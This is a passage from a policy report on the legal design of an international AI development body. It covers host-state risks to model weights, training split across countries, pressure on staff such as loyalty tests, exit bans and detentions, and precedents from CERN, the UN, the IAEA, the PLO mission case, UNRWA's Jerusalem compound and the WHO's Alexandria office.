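| ESA | Seven European countries, French Guiana | Mostly. One annex binds all members, with local additions |
| IAEA | Austria, Monaco | No. They depend on each host's agreements |
| SKA Observatory | United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa | A common minimum, with an agreement for each host |
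| ESO | Germany, Chile | Among members, but not in Chile |

The SKA Observatory's arrangement is probably the best starting point for an AI development body, as long as no host agreement can reduce the common minimum.

### What falls to the level of the weakest host

Suppose an AI development body has data centres in all nine of Forethought's founding countries, and each holds a complete copy of the weights. Eight hosts have accepted strict rules on archives. The ninth has a broad security clause and uses it to copy the drives. The other eight hosts' rules then give the weights little protection, because the copied weights work as well as the originals.

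The effect can be large even if each host is fairly trustworthy. If each of nine hosts had a 2% chance of copying the weights in a given year, and these chances were independent, the probability that at least one would do it is:

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17, or 17%

With a single host, the chance would be 2%. These figures are illustrative, and the chances would not really be independent, since several of the nine governments share intelligence and might act together or restrain one another. But adding hosts increases the risk to secrecy unless each new host has less to copy. Splitting the encryption key among the founders helps protect stored weights, but not a running model.

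Having several sites limits the damage from a seizure. If one host seized the data centre on its territory, the body would keep its other machines and its own copies of the model. With good backups, it would lose everything only if every host turned against it at about the same time. More sites therefore make the body harder to destroy but easier to spy on, and the founders would have to decide which risk they fear more.

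Lawsuits are an intermediate case. A customer with a choice of courts will sue where the body has least immunity, which under current law is probably the United States. But the judgment would be hard to enforce against computers in a country whose treaty forbids seizing them, so a generous Dutch or British agreement would keep some of its value.

### Whether dividing the sites limits a host's leverage

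Forethought's division of computing power gives the United States far more leverage than the other hosts. The United States would have half, and each of the other eight founders would have a sixteenth if they shared the rest equally. A training run that needs 90 days on all the chips would take 96 days if one of the eight closed its data centre and 180 days if the United States closed its data centres, assuming engineers could spread the work freely across the remaining chips. A six-day delay would give a smaller host little bargaining power, but a three-month delay might decide who builds a new system first.

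The other founders would still be better off than if all the chips were on American soil. After a takeover they would have half the chips and a copy of the latest model, so the United States could gain a lead but not a monopoly. It is less certain that they could use their half, because American companies would probably employ many of the engineers, and chips need spare parts and software updates from suppliers that the United States might control.

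The founders could reduce this leverage by capping any one host's share of the chips at, say, a quarter. The United States might reject such a cap, since it would be the largest investor and its companies have the most experience running large data centres. The cap would also give more governments an opportunity to copy the weights.

Dividing the sites between countries could help the body most before it builds anything. The body could give every country that wanted a data centre the same draft agreement and start building where the government signed first. It could also ask each host to match the best terms that any other host had granted. In 1972 France wanted to avoid differences from the Swiss rules, which suggests that hosts do sometimes adjust to each other, but CERN was popular with its hosts and had a specific reason to build on that border. A host with cheap electricity and half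 the body's chips could more easily insist on its own terms.

### A training run in two countries

Engineers can divide a training run between two sites in different ways, and the choice has legal consequences. In data parallelism, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different text, and the sites regularly combine the resulting changes to the model. In pipeline parallelism, each site holds only some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the other.

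With data parallelism, either host could copy the complete weights, but if one site closed, the other could continue at half speed. With pipeline parallelism, a host that seized its site would get only part of the model, but the run would stop at both sites. Pipeline parallelism is also impractical over long distances. A signal between Virginia and the Netherlands takes at least 30 milliseconds each way, so the chips would be idle much of the time. Data parallelism works better at such distances. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before they exchange updates. An organization with sites on both sides of the Atlantic would probably use something similar, and would have to keep a full copy of the weights in each country.

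The updates also need protection in transit between sites. CERN's agreement with Switzerland forbids censorship of CERN's official communications, whatever channel they use, and its agreement with France makes official correspondence inviolable. A host might argue that a stream of numbers between two computers is not correspondence, so the founders should name the data link in both host agreements. The agreements should also ban interception, because a host could record the stream without delaying or changing it.

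Differences in safety rules are harder to handle. Suppose Dutch rules require an inspector's approval before a model passes a certain size, and the United States has no such requirement. If each country's law applied only on its own territory, as at CERN, the inspector could stop the Dutch half of the run, but the body could disconnect the Dutch site and continue in Virginia. The Dutch chips would then be idle, and the model would be delayed by a few months but still be built.

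CERN's labour rule would not solve this. If the law of the country with the larger share of the computation governed the whole run, the body could choose its regulator by moving a few per cent of the work. If the work were split evenly, the rule would not determine which law applied. CERN also makes the estimate itself, which is tolerable when the estimate determines how many days off a contractor's staff get, but not when it determines whether anybody may inspect a dangerous model.

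It would be better to attach the approval to the run than to the site, so that no site could continue past a hold point until a joint inspectorate approved. If a host found a danger between hold points, it could order a halt in its own territory, and the other sites would have to pause for a few days while the inspectors examined the evidence. A government could abuse this power to delay a project it disliked, so the treaty should prevent it from ordering a second halt on the same evidence.

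The inspectors would need access at every site. A Dutch inspector might need records from Virginia to explain a suspicious test result at Noordwijk. CERN's labour inspectors have a similar right to cross the border to check a contract subject to their country's law.

The founders would also need a clearer rule on command than CERN has. Its emergency agreement requires France and Switzerland to consult each other if an emergency endangers both, but does not specify who decides if they disagree. At CERN this should rarely matter, because a fire usually starts on one side of the border. But a dangerous model would be running in both countries at once, so both governments could claim command from the start. The treaty could put each host in charge at its own site and provide that, if their orders conflict, the order to stop prevails until both agree to restart.

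## Staff and pressure from their home governments

A government that could not enter a data centre could still question one of its own citizens who worked there. An engineer who understands a training method takes that knowledge home with her, and the rules on premises and archives do little to protect it. To protect it, an AI development body would have to rely on its officials' immunities and on its members' promise not to give those officials orders.

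### What officials are promised

Article 10 of CERN's Protocol makes officials immune from legal process for what they do, say or write in the exercise of their functions and within the limits of their duties. The immunity continues after they leave, so a government cannot wait for an engineer to resign and then prosecute her for her work. It does not cover driving offences or what she does in her private life, so police who suspect her of tax evasion can arrest her like anyone else.

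A state may deny its own citizens and permanent residents some of the other privileges, including exemption from immigration controls and the help diplomats' families get to return home in an international crisis. It must still grant them immunity for official acts, although the UK's order on CERN appears to deny it.

CERN's Director-General also has diplomatic status, which includes immunity from arrest. Article 12 lets a state refuse this status to its own citizens. If an AI development body copied the rule and appointed an American director, the United States could arrest her over a private matter, though it could not prosecute her for running the organization.

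ESA's annex gives staff much the same protection as CERN's Protocol and lets states withhold a similar list of privileges from their own nationals. It also requires member states to take all appropriate measures to help staff enter, stay in and leave their territory, with no exception for their own nationals. CERN's Protocol has no equivalent requirement, which matters if a government stops an engineer from travelling.

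The IAEA's *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) gives staff immunity for official acts with no exception for nationals, but it lets each state make reservations when it joins. The IAEA's April 2025 list of reservations includes at least seven states that deny the agency's immunities to their own citizens working at home, among them Chile, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. Pakistan made a similar reservation in 1963 but narrowed it three years later so that Pakistani staff kept their immunity for official acts. The founders of an AI development body should forbid reservations about nationals' immunity.

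An AI development body would also need a definition of who counts as an official. CERN defines this in its own staff rules, so an organization with the same arrangement could protect a researcher on loan from a university by including her in its rules. The IAEA's agreement excludes locally recruited staff paid by the hour. It gives immunity from arrest to outside experts on missions for the agency, but not to most of its ordinary officials. An AI development body could extend that immunity to engineers travelling on its business.

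### Loyalty tests at the United Nations

Immunity helps officials after they have acted, while Article 100 of the UN Charter is meant to keep governments from influencing them beforehand. It forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and requires member states to respect the international character of the staff's work and not to try to influence them. The founding treaties of CERN, ESA and the IAEA contain similar rules.

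The first serious test came in 1952, when a federal grand jury in New York and a subcommittee of the US Senate questioned American employees of the UN about communism. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, asked three lawyers for advice and then dismissed employees who had refused. He also let FBI agents fingerprint and question American staff inside the UN's New York headquarters, which the agents could not have entered without his consent. His successor, Dag Hammarskjöld, ended the practice in late 1953.

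President Truman made the investigations routine in January 1953 with Executive Order 10422. Under the order, the US government investigated American UN employees and applicants and gave the Secretary-General its findings on their loyalty. The Secretary-General still decided whom to hire or dismiss, but in practice he had to weigh the opinion of the government that paid the largest share of the UN's budget.

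Twenty-one of the dismissed employees went to the UN's administrative tribunal, which ruled for eleven of them. Lie's successor refused to take back those the tribunal wanted reinstated, so the tribunal awarded them compensation instead. The awards totaled about $180,000, and the United States objected to paying. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the Assembly could refuse to pay. In its 1954 *Effect of Awards* opinion, the court ruled 9 to 3 that it could not, because the Assembly had set up a real court whose judgments bound the UN. The employees then received their money.

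In 1955 the International Labour Organization's tribunal ruled for Americans at UNESCO who had lost their posts after refusing to fill in loyalty questionnaires. A similar ruling came from an American court only in 1984, when the First Circuit held that the loyalty test violated the constitutional right to free speech, in a case brought by a doctor who had applied to work for the World Health Organization. Stephen Breyer, who later dissented in the case of the Indian power plant, wrote the opinion.

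Immunity gave the staff little protection in 1952 because it covered official acts, and the questions were mostly about their politics. The staff also came under pressure through the organization's own chief. An AI development body should expect the same, since a member with half the votes could tell the director that it had lost confidence in an engineer.

### Staff on loan from a government

A seconded employee works for an organization while still employed by a government or company. Almost all Soviet citizens at the UN were seconded, on contracts of a few years. Their government chose them and decided what job they would have afterwards, so it rarely needed to break Article 100 openly to influence them.

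Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen in the UN Secretariat, applied for asylum in the United States in February 1983 and resigned from his Soviet government post. His UN superiors valued his work and wanted to keep him. But the Secretary-General let his contract expire that December, on the ground that a secondment contract could not be renewed without the Soviet government's agreement.

Yakimetz lost before the UN's tribunal, and the International Court of Justice then reviewed the case. In 1987 the judges held by 11 to 3 that the tribunal had made no error about the Charter, but they stressed that they were not deciding whether they would have reached the same result. The opinion therefore supports governments less than it may appear to, but it left a capable official without a job after his government withdrew its support.

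The IAEA had earlier lost a comparable case. Its Director General refused to extend the contract of Rosescu, a Romanian employee, because Romania objected. In 1980 the International Labour Organization's tribunal ruled that a director may not put a member state's wishes ahead of the organization's interests. The tribunals' different conclusions suggest that the contract's wording matters a great deal. An AI development body could give every seconded engineer the right to switch to an ordinary contract without her former employer's consent.

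### Staff whom their own state detains

A UN human rights body had asked Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian lawyer, to write a report on young people. In 1987 he failed to appear in Geneva. Romania claimed he had a heart condition, while Mazilu wrote the authorities would not let him leave. Romania also argued that an expert's immunities did not apply in his own country.

The International Court of Justice held unanimously in December 1989 that experts on UN missions have their immunities against their own state too, unless that state has made a valid reservation. The court was not asked to decide whether Romania had violated Mazilu's rights, and did not. Its opinion could not have forced Romania to let him travel. The revolution that overthrew Romania's government began the next day and freed him.

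China's detention of Meng Hongwei in 2018 shows the limits of immunity for official acts. Meng was president of Interpol, the police organization based in Lyon, and also a vice-minister in the Chinese government. He flew home in September and disappeared. Interpol asked China for an explanation and soon received and accepted his resignation. In January 2020, a Chinese court sentenced him to thirteen and a half years in prison for taking bribes.

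The charges concerned his career in China, so immunity for his work at Interpol would not have covered them even if China had been obliged to grant it. A government that wanted to detain an AI engineer could likewise charge her with something unrelated to her job, and the organization would have to prove that the charge was a pretext.

The most serious current case is in Yemen, where the Houthi movement controls the capital. Arab News' *Security Council condemns death of UN rights worker in Houthi jail* reports that the Houthis detained more than 70 people working with the UN and aid organizations in June 2024 and accused them of belonging to a spy network, which the UN denies. The UN maintains that its Yemeni staff are immune for official acts even in Yemen, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for release of personnel detained by Houthis in Yemen* (2026).

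The Houthis have nevertheless begun to prosecute some of them. Citing Human Rights Watch, Patrika's *यमन में हूतियों की कैद में 77 UN कर्मचारी* (2026) reported in October that the Houthis had sent at least eight people, including two UN employees and a UN consultant, for trial on spying charges since 18 August. The charges can carry the death penalty. On 31 October the UN announced that Mohammed al-Shami, a Yemeni who worked for its human rights office, had died in custody. He was the second UN employee to die in Houthi detention.

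On 1 December the Security Council demanded the release of all the detainees. The next day the UN's envoy told the council that the Houthis still held 70 current and five former UN employees, according to UA.News' *UN envoy warns of dangerous escalation in Yemen war*. Yeni Şafak's *UN condemns broadcast of coerced statement* (2026) reports that a UN spokesman had already conceded that appeals to the council and to influential countries had not produced "the results we needed".

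The Houthis are not Yemen's internationally recognized government, and they have less to lose from breaking a treaty than a founding government of an AI development body would. They also control a population that needs UN aid. The UN called aid work in Houthi areas "untenable" because of the detentions, according to Arab News' *Houthi detentions mean aid is 'untenable' in militia-held Yemen*. But stopping the aid hurts hungry people before it hurts the Houthis. An AI development body could instead cut off the offending government's access to its models.

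Critics quoted in The New Arab's *UN faces criticism after Yemeni employee dies in Houthi custody* accuse the UN of treating local staff differently from foreign staff. Any organization that employs people in their home countries has this problem to some extent, because it can evacuate foreign staff more easily than local staff who live there with their families.

### What a government could do to AI researchers

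Official-act immunity blocks lawsuits, prosecutions and court orders about an engineer's work, but a government has many ways to pressure her without going to court.

**Security clearances.** If member states gave the body classified information, some engineers would need a security clearance, which is a government's permission to see its secrets. Losing that clearance could end an engineer's career at the body. Immunity does not prevent a government from withdrawing a clearance, because the withdrawal is not legal process. US judges will rarely question such a decision, following the Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

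An engineer who once held a security clearance may also have signed a lifelong secrecy agreement. In 1980 the US Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, give up his earnings from a book he published without the agency's approval. If an engineer used secrets covered by such an agreement in her work for the body, the government would argue that she had broken an earlier promise, and the body would argue that she was performing an official act. No court appears to have settled the question.

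**Export rules.** Under US regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Two colleagues in Virginia could therefore need a licence to discuss a controlled chip design if one of them was Chinese. The rules exempt published information and most research intended for publication, but an AI development body would keep its best methods secret, so the exemptions would not cover them.

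The scope of the regulations can change quickly. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and in May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

Immunity would probably stop the United States from prosecuting an official for explaining a method to a colleague. It would not protect a contractor, so a company that built models for the body could refuse to let its engineers talk to some of the body's staff. ESA's annex and the IAEA's agreement exempt those organizations from export restrictions, but only for goods and articles, and knowledge is arguably neither. CERN's Protocol exempts it from export duties but does not mention export restrictions. The Protocol also bans restrictions on circulating information material, which might help with a written report, but less clearly with a conversation.

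Some export rules also apply to citizens abroad. When the United States restricted Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China in October 2022, the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers there. A similar rule about training large AI models could stop half the staff of a laboratory at Noordwijk from working, without an American official entering the building.

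**Secrecy orders on inventions.** The US Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep an invention secret if publishing the patent application would harm national security. Breaking the order is a crime. Each order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it, and thousands are in force. An engineer's immunity might block a prosecution if she filed the application as part of her job, though this too seems untested. An organization can mostly avoid the problem by not applying for patents, as AI companies already do for many training methods.

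Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens to support and co-operate with the country's intelligence work in accordance with the law. People who obstruct that work risk detention or prosecution. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty applies to Chinese citizens abroad. If China were a member of the body, it would probably violate an official's immunity by punishing her for refusing to reveal the body's secrets. If China did not join, as in Forethought's plan, it would not owe the body's Chinese employees any immunity.

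Other governments can also compel their citizens to talk. US courts can summon an American living abroad as a witness, and in 1932 the Supreme Court upheld heavy fines on Harry Blackmer, an oil executive who refused to return from France to testify. Such a summons is legal process, so an official could rely on her immunity to refuse questions about her work.

A government can cancel a passport without a lawsuit. In 1981 the US Supreme Court allowed the State Department to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's sources abroad.

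China adopted broader rules in 2026. The *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in force since 15 September, lets ministries stop a citizen from leaving if she has broken rules on technology exports and may have endangered the country's technological security. This ban has no maximum length. Another provision allows bans of six months to three years, starting the day the person returns, for unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security. The authorities need not tell the person the reasons if doing so could affect national security.

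Song and Guan (2026), two Chinese lawyers, point out that the technology ban requires an actual violation, so a person's job or employer alone is not enough. They still advise key technical staff to check before travelling whether export controls cover what they know. A political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) warns that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted".

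Separate restrictions might prevent a Chinese researcher from taking a job at an international body in the first place. Leading AI staff at private Chinese companies have needed approval for foreign travel since earlier in 2026, according to *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Business Times and based on unnamed sources.

A treaty could require members to accept the organization's own travel document, as parties to the IAEA agreement accept the UN's. This would help an engineer whose passport was cancelled while she was abroad. It would not clearly oblige her own country to let her leave, so the founders should add a rule like ESA's on departure. ESA's annex also has a security clause, so a government could still claim that an exit ban was a security precaution.

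A government could call up one of the body's engineers and assign her to a military laboratory. ESA exempts its staff from military service, but a state may refuse the exemption to its own nationals, the people it is most likely to call up. The IAEA's agreement exempts nationals only if their government has approved their names on a list. For nationals not on the list, the agency can request a postponement when their work is essential. South Korea, one of the nine founding states in Forethought's proposal, has conscription and excluded locally recruited IAEA staff from both the exemption and the postponement provision.

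The immunities of officials sometimes extend to a spouse or children in matters such as immigration, but no clause protects a parent or brother in the home country. According to the Bloomberg report, China now requires some AI executives' spouses and children to obtain approval for foreign trips. An engineer abroad whose relative cannot leave has a strong reason to co-operate with the home government. ESA must give its member governments the names, titles and addresses of its protected staff from time to time.

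A government or company that lends an engineer to the body can normally recall her under her original contract. Immunity covers what she did while at the body but gives her no right to stay there.

| Pressure | Does immunity for official acts block it? | Treaty clause that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a clearance | No | Joint vetting, with no veto for one member |
| Export rules | Probably, for officials; not for contractors | Permission for all project staff to share technical knowledge |
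| Secrecy order | Perhaps; untested | An exemption for the body's inventions |
| Order to help an intelligence service | Probably, if the state is a party; untested | A ban on asking staff for the body's secrets |
| Exit ban or cancelled passport | No | A right to leave, and the body's own travel document |
| Military call-up | No | An exemption that includes nationals |
| Pressure on relatives | No | Confidential staff lists, which would help only a little |
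| Recall | No | A right to transfer to the body's own staff |

### An order during home leave

Suppose an engineer who works for the body in the Netherlands visits her home country, another member state that has accepted a treaty with CERN's immunities and a rule like Article 100. During her visit, an intelligence officer invites her for coffee and asks how her team keeps very large training runs from failing.

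A request from an officer of an engineer's home government to reveal a secret method probably already breaks the treaty, because keeping the method secret is part of her job and the state has promised not to influence how she does it. She should refuse and call the body's lawyers, who can protest to the foreign ministry and suspend her remote access to the body's computers.

Two days later she receives a written order to describe the method or face prison. The government argues that refusing would be a private act because she is on holiday. The organization replies that her duty of confidentiality continues while she is on leave, and that otherwise any government could get round the immunity by waiting until staff go on holiday. The organization's argument is stronger, but no court has tested it. The treaty also protects any official documents on her work laptop.

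The director should then certify that the order concerns her official work. In 1999 the International Court of Justice considered a similar certificate from the UN Secretary-General. Malaysian companies had sued Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who was investigating judicial independence for the UN, over his comments in a magazine. The judges held that national courts must presume that such a certificate is correct and may set it aside only for "the most compelling reasons". The case concerned the UN's immunities convention, so a tribunal applying a different treaty might give a director's certificate less weight.

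Next the government cites its right to take security precautions. If it suspected that the method could help terrorists, it might have an argument for asking whether the method was safe. A demand for the full technical details would be much harder to justify, particularly if the government had its own AI programme. The organization could offer to answer the safety question through a joint inspectorate instead.

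The government could also ask the director to waive the engineer's immunity. Under CERN's rules, the director decides for an ordinary official, and the Council decides for the director. The engineer has no say, because the immunity exists for the organization's benefit. The director must waive immunity that impedes justice, unless a waiver would defeat the immunity's purpose. Making an engineer reveal secrets would defeat that purpose, so the director should refuse.

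The answer could be different if the police had good evidence that she had sold the method to a foreign company. The director might then have to waive her immunity for that charge, but could limit the waiver so that nobody could question her about the method. Under the IAEA's agreement, the agency waives immunity when "in its opinion" the conditions are met. CERN's Protocol omits these words, so a tribunal could probably examine a refusal more closely. ESA's member states can take such a refusal to arbitration, where the agency answers for the damage in place of its employee.

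If the government still insists, the body can start arbitration under CERN's rules, but choosing the arbitrators may take months. The IAEA's agreement refers such disputes to the International Court of Justice for an opinion that both sides must accept, though China and Russia have rejected this procedure. Meanwhile, the government may stop the engineer from leaving the country, and CERN's text does not clearly forbid this. The body can demand her release and later claim compensation in its own name, based on the reasoning in the Court's 1949 opinion about the UN.

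She might well give in before then. The body would lose less if no single engineer knew the whole method, and it could pay for those who knew the most to meet their families in another country.

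## When a host breaks its agreement, and whether the organization can move

Treaties give an international organization several ways to complain about a host state, but very few ways to make it comply. If the host detained an engineer or occupied a data centre, an AI development body could wait months for a tribunal, and would have to decide whether to keep pressing its claim or move its work to another country.

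### Consultation, arbitration and pressure

The CERN Protocol and the UN's headquarters agreement with the United States both call for the parties to negotiate first in a dispute. The UN also has a standing committee of member states that hears complaints about the host. The State of Palestine's *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Permanent Observer* (2025) went to the committee's chair on the day the United States announced it was revoking Palestinian officials' visas. The committee can make recommendations but cannot order the host to do anything.

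If negotiations fail, Article 18 of the CERN Protocol lets either CERN or a member state take the other to arbitration. Article 17 lets one state bring a case against another. A similar provision could be very useful to the smaller founders of an AI development body. If the United States used its majority to stop the body from bringing a claim against the United States, the Netherlands or Japan could bring one in its own name.

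Under Article 19, each side appoints one arbitrator and those two choose a third. If one side has not acted within two months of a request, the other can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to appoint that side's arbitrator. The award is final and binding, but the Protocol has no procedure for enforcing it against a state. The rule that lets claimants sue to enforce an award applies only to awards against CERN.

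Section 21 of the United Nations headquarters agreement also provides for three arbitrators. The President of the International Court can choose the third if the first two cannot agree, but nobody can appoint an arbitrator for a side that refuses to name one. Section 21's one advantage over CERN's text is that either side can ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion from the Court during the arbitration, and both must obey the tribunal's interim decision until the Court gives its opinion.

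Only UN organs and authorized agencies can request advisory opinions. An AI development body founded by nine states would have to persuade the General Assembly to ask for one. An opinion is not binding unless a treaty makes it so, as the UN's 1946 convention on immunities does for disputes between the UN and its members.

The founders could also agree to let the International Court of Justice decide disputes between them. Its judgments are binding, and the Security Council can act to enforce them, but the United States and the United Kingdom can veto such action. The United States used its veto this way in 1986, after losing a case to Nicaragua.

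The remaining option is pressure from other members. International law allows a state injured by a breach to suspend some of its own obligations towards the offender, in proportion to the injury, until the offender complies. The Netherlands, for example, might stop sharing research it had promised to the host. A treaty could make this easier by suspending the host's votes and access to models as soon as an arbitrator found a serious breach.

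| Remedy | Who can start it | What happens if the host will not comply |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Either side | The complaint becomes public, but nobody can order a remedy |
| Arbitration under the CERN Protocol | CERN or any state party | The award is binding, with no procedure for enforcing it against a state |
| Arbitration under Section 21 | The UN or the United States | The award is binding, but the host can stall by naming no arbitrator |
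| Advisory opinion | UN organs and authorized agencies | The opinion binds the host only if a treaty makes it binding |
| Pressure from members | Any member, within the limits of international law | The outcome depends on what the host needs from the others |

### The attempt to close the PLO's mission

The UN tried to use Section 21 in 1988. In 1974 the General Assembly had invited the PLO to attend its sessions as an observer, and the PLO had opened a mission in New York. The office was on East 65th Street, outside the headquarters district, so the ban on entering the district did not protect it. The UN relied instead on Sections 11 to 13 of the headquarters agreement, which require the United States to let the UN's invitees enter and stay in the country for official work.

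Congress outlawed PLO offices in December 1987, although the US Secretary of State had already accepted that closing the mission would break the agreement. The UN Secretary-General asked for an assurance that the mission could stay, did not receive one, and invoked the agreement's arbitration clause, Section 21, in January 1988. The UN named its arbitrator on 11 February. The United States did not name one and said it was still evaluating the situation.

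On 2 March the General Assembly asked the International Court whether the United States had to arbitrate. Nine days later, the US government told the UN that the Attorney General considered himself bound to close the mission, whatever the agreement required. It added that arbitration "would not serve a useful purpose".

The judges answered within eight weeks, holding unanimously in the International Court of Justice's *Applicability of the Obligation to Arbitrate under Section 21* (1988) that the United States had to arbitrate. They treated the existence of a dispute as an objective question, so a government could not avoid arbitration by declining to defend its conduct. The UN also did not have to wait for the American courts, because Section 21 was meant to settle disputes without going to them first. The judges did not decide whether closing the mission would break the agreement, because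 the General Assembly had not asked them to.

The United States still did not arbitrate. Its government had sued in New York to close the mission, and Judge Edmund Palmieri ruled on 29 June, in a decision annexed to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988). Palmieri refused to order arbitration because he thought the executive had to decide how the country would honour its treaties. He also refused to close the mission, because Congress had not clearly overridden the headquarters agreement. On 29 August the government announced it would not appeal.

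The UN won because of the wording of an American statute, which applied "notwithstanding any provision of the law to the contrary" but did not mention treaties. Palmieri declined to defer to the International Court's opinion.

CERN's two-month rule would have prevented the United States from blocking the appointment of a tribunal. But two months is too long for a dispute over a training run or copied weights. An AI development body could name emergency arbitrators when it signs each host agreement and authorize them to hear a case even if the host does not take part.

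### Visas for Arafat and Abbas

A few months later, the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the PLO's chairman, who wanted to address the General Assembly. Section 13 of the headquarters agreement requires the United States to grant visas to the UN's invitees "as promptly as possible". Under Section 12, their right of transit applies regardless of relations between their government and the United States. The United States argued that it could still exclude people on security grounds, partly because Congress had preserved this right when it approved the agreement in 1947, but the UN has never accepted that argument.

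In the UN General Assembly's *43/48. Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988), adopted on 30 November, member states called the refusal a violation of the agreement. The United States replied the next day that it saw "no basis for changing our decision", according to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988). On 2 December the Assembly voted to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva from 13 to 15 December, and Arafat spoke there. The UN General Assembly's *43/49. Report of the Committee on Relations with the Host Country* (1988) records 154 votes in favour. Only the United States and Israel voted against, and the United Kingdom abstained.

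The UN could do this because it already had a large office in Geneva and needed only a hall and interpreters for three days. It did not try to move its headquarters.

On 29 August 2025 the United States revoked the visas of Mahmoud Abbas, the Palestinian president, and 80 other officials. *U.S. revokes visas of Palestinian president, other officials* (Lee, 2025) reports that the United States exempted officials assigned to the Palestinian mission at the UN. The State Department accused the Palestinian leadership of breaking its commitments and undermining the prospects for peace. Abbas addressed the UN General Assembly by video.

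The United States refused the visas again in September 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation* that one of its reasons was the Palestinians' pursuit of legal action against Israel in international courts. The Assembly voted 152 to 3 to allow another video address. According to Reuters' *UN allows Palestinian president to again speak via video* (2026), the resolution also lets Palestinian leaders take part in UN meetings by video throughout 2027 if they cannot travel.

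The Secretary-General expressed deep regret and promised to keep talking to the American authorities, according to AFP's *UN chief 'deeply regrets' US visa refusal to Palestinian President Abbas* (2026). The UN does not appear to have started arbitration in either year. Abbas was able to speak by video, but this also reduced the consequences of the refusal for the United States, because the meeting could go ahead in New York.

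If a host refused or delayed visas, the board of an AI development body could meet by video, but inspectors would still need to examine the servers in person, and engineers would need to be there to replace failed chips. The host agreement could set a deadline for visas, perhaps ten days, and require the host to admit anyone whose application it had not answered by then. A host would probably insist on an exception for people it suspected of spying. If it used that exception, an arbitrator could review its evidence in private.

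### UNRWA's compound in East Jerusalem

Israel has gone much further against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. On 28 October 2024, its parliament passed laws banning the agency from operating in Israel and barring officials from contact with it. Israel accused UNRWA staff of belonging to Hamas and taking part in the attack of 7 October 2023. UNRWA dismissed several employees but said Israel had not provided evidence for all its allegations. Israel also ended a 1967 agreement in which it had promised to facilitate the agency's work.

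UNRWA had used a compound in the Sheikh Jarrah area of East Jerusalem since 1952, but stopped at the start of 2025 after Israel ordered it to leave. On 22 October 2025, the International Court of Justice concluded in an advisory opinion requested by the General Assembly that Israel must respect the UN's immunities in the occupied Palestinian territory, including the inviolability of UNRWA's premises. Israel rejected the opinion.

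In December Israel passed another law, which banned supplying water and electricity to UNRWA's properties and allowed the state to take back land in East Jerusalem. On 20 January 2026, Israeli forces entered the compound, removed its guards and brought in bulldozers, according to Reuters' *Israel Demolishes Buildings in UN Palestinian Agency’s East Jerusalem Compound* (2026). They destroyed most of the structures. The main building survived, but looters and a fire damaged it, according to Ynet's *UN chief threatens legal action against Israel over demolition of UNRWA compound*.

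Israel denied that it had broken the law. Its foreign ministry claimed that the state owned the compound, that the UN no longer had staff there, and that the site therefore had no immunity (Shalev, 2026, *Israel starts demolishing UN agency headquarters in East Jerusalem after ban*). UNRWA replied that the demolition violated the UN's privileges and immunities. The 1946 convention, which Israel joined in 1949, makes UN premises inviolable, with no exception for temporarily empty buildings.

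The UN Secretary-General had warned Israel on 8 January that he might take the matter to the International Court, according to i24NEWS's *UN condemns Israel over demolition of UNRWA headquarters in Jerusalem* (2026). He repeated the warning about three weeks after the demolition. On 25 August he condemned Israeli forces for unlawfully entering UNRWA's Kalandia Training Centre, which Israel was seizing and beginning to dismantle, according to Arab News' *UN chief blasts ‘unlawful’ Israeli entry into UNRWA’s Kalandia center* (2026). The Israeli government cited UNRWA employees' involvement in terrorism as its reason, according to i24NEWS's *UN condemns 'unlawful seizure' of UNRWA facility in East Jerusalem* (2026).

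This is strong evidence that a clear treaty and a ruling from the International Court of Justice may not protect a building from a determined government. It is weaker evidence about how a country that helped found an AI development body would behave as its host. UNRWA was not a joint project that Israel helped found, and the UN and most countries regard East Jerusalem as occupied territory. A founding host would have paid for the AI body and would want its models.

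Israel banned official contact with UNRWA and ordered it out of its premises about a year before demolishing buildings in the Sheikh Jarrah compound. The Kalandia centre lost its electricity on 28 January 2026, eight days after that demolition. The power cut stopped training for more than 300 people, and Israeli forces seized the centre almost seven months later. A host could similarly make a data centre unusable and later argue that the empty building had no immunity. An AI development body's agreement should therefore state that a site remains inviolable after the staff leave, until the body gives it up in writing.

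### The WHO's office in Alexandria

An organization that wants to leave also has duties to its host. The leading authority is the International Court of Justice's 1980 opinion on the World Health Organization's regional office in Alexandria. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, Arab governments wanted to move the office to Amman, Jordan. The WHO's 1951 agreement with Egypt let either side request a revision and, if a year of negotiations failed, end the agreement with two years' notice. Governments disagreed about whether this clause applied to moving the office, so the WHO's assembly asked the Court for its opinion.

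The judges thought the question was broader than the clause. The WHO and Egypt had co-operated in Alexandria for three decades, and the judges found that this relationship created duties on both sides:

1. They had to consult in good faith about the conditions for a move and how to carry it out.
2. If the move went ahead, they had to negotiate arrangements that would cause as little harm as possible to the WHO's work and Egypt's interests.
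3. Whichever side wanted the move had to give the other reasonable notice.

The opinion did not set a notice period, because what is reasonable depends on the case. But the judges thought the periods in host agreements, including the two years in Egypt's, gave some indication of what is reasonable. The office stayed in Alexandria until the WHO moved it to Cairo.

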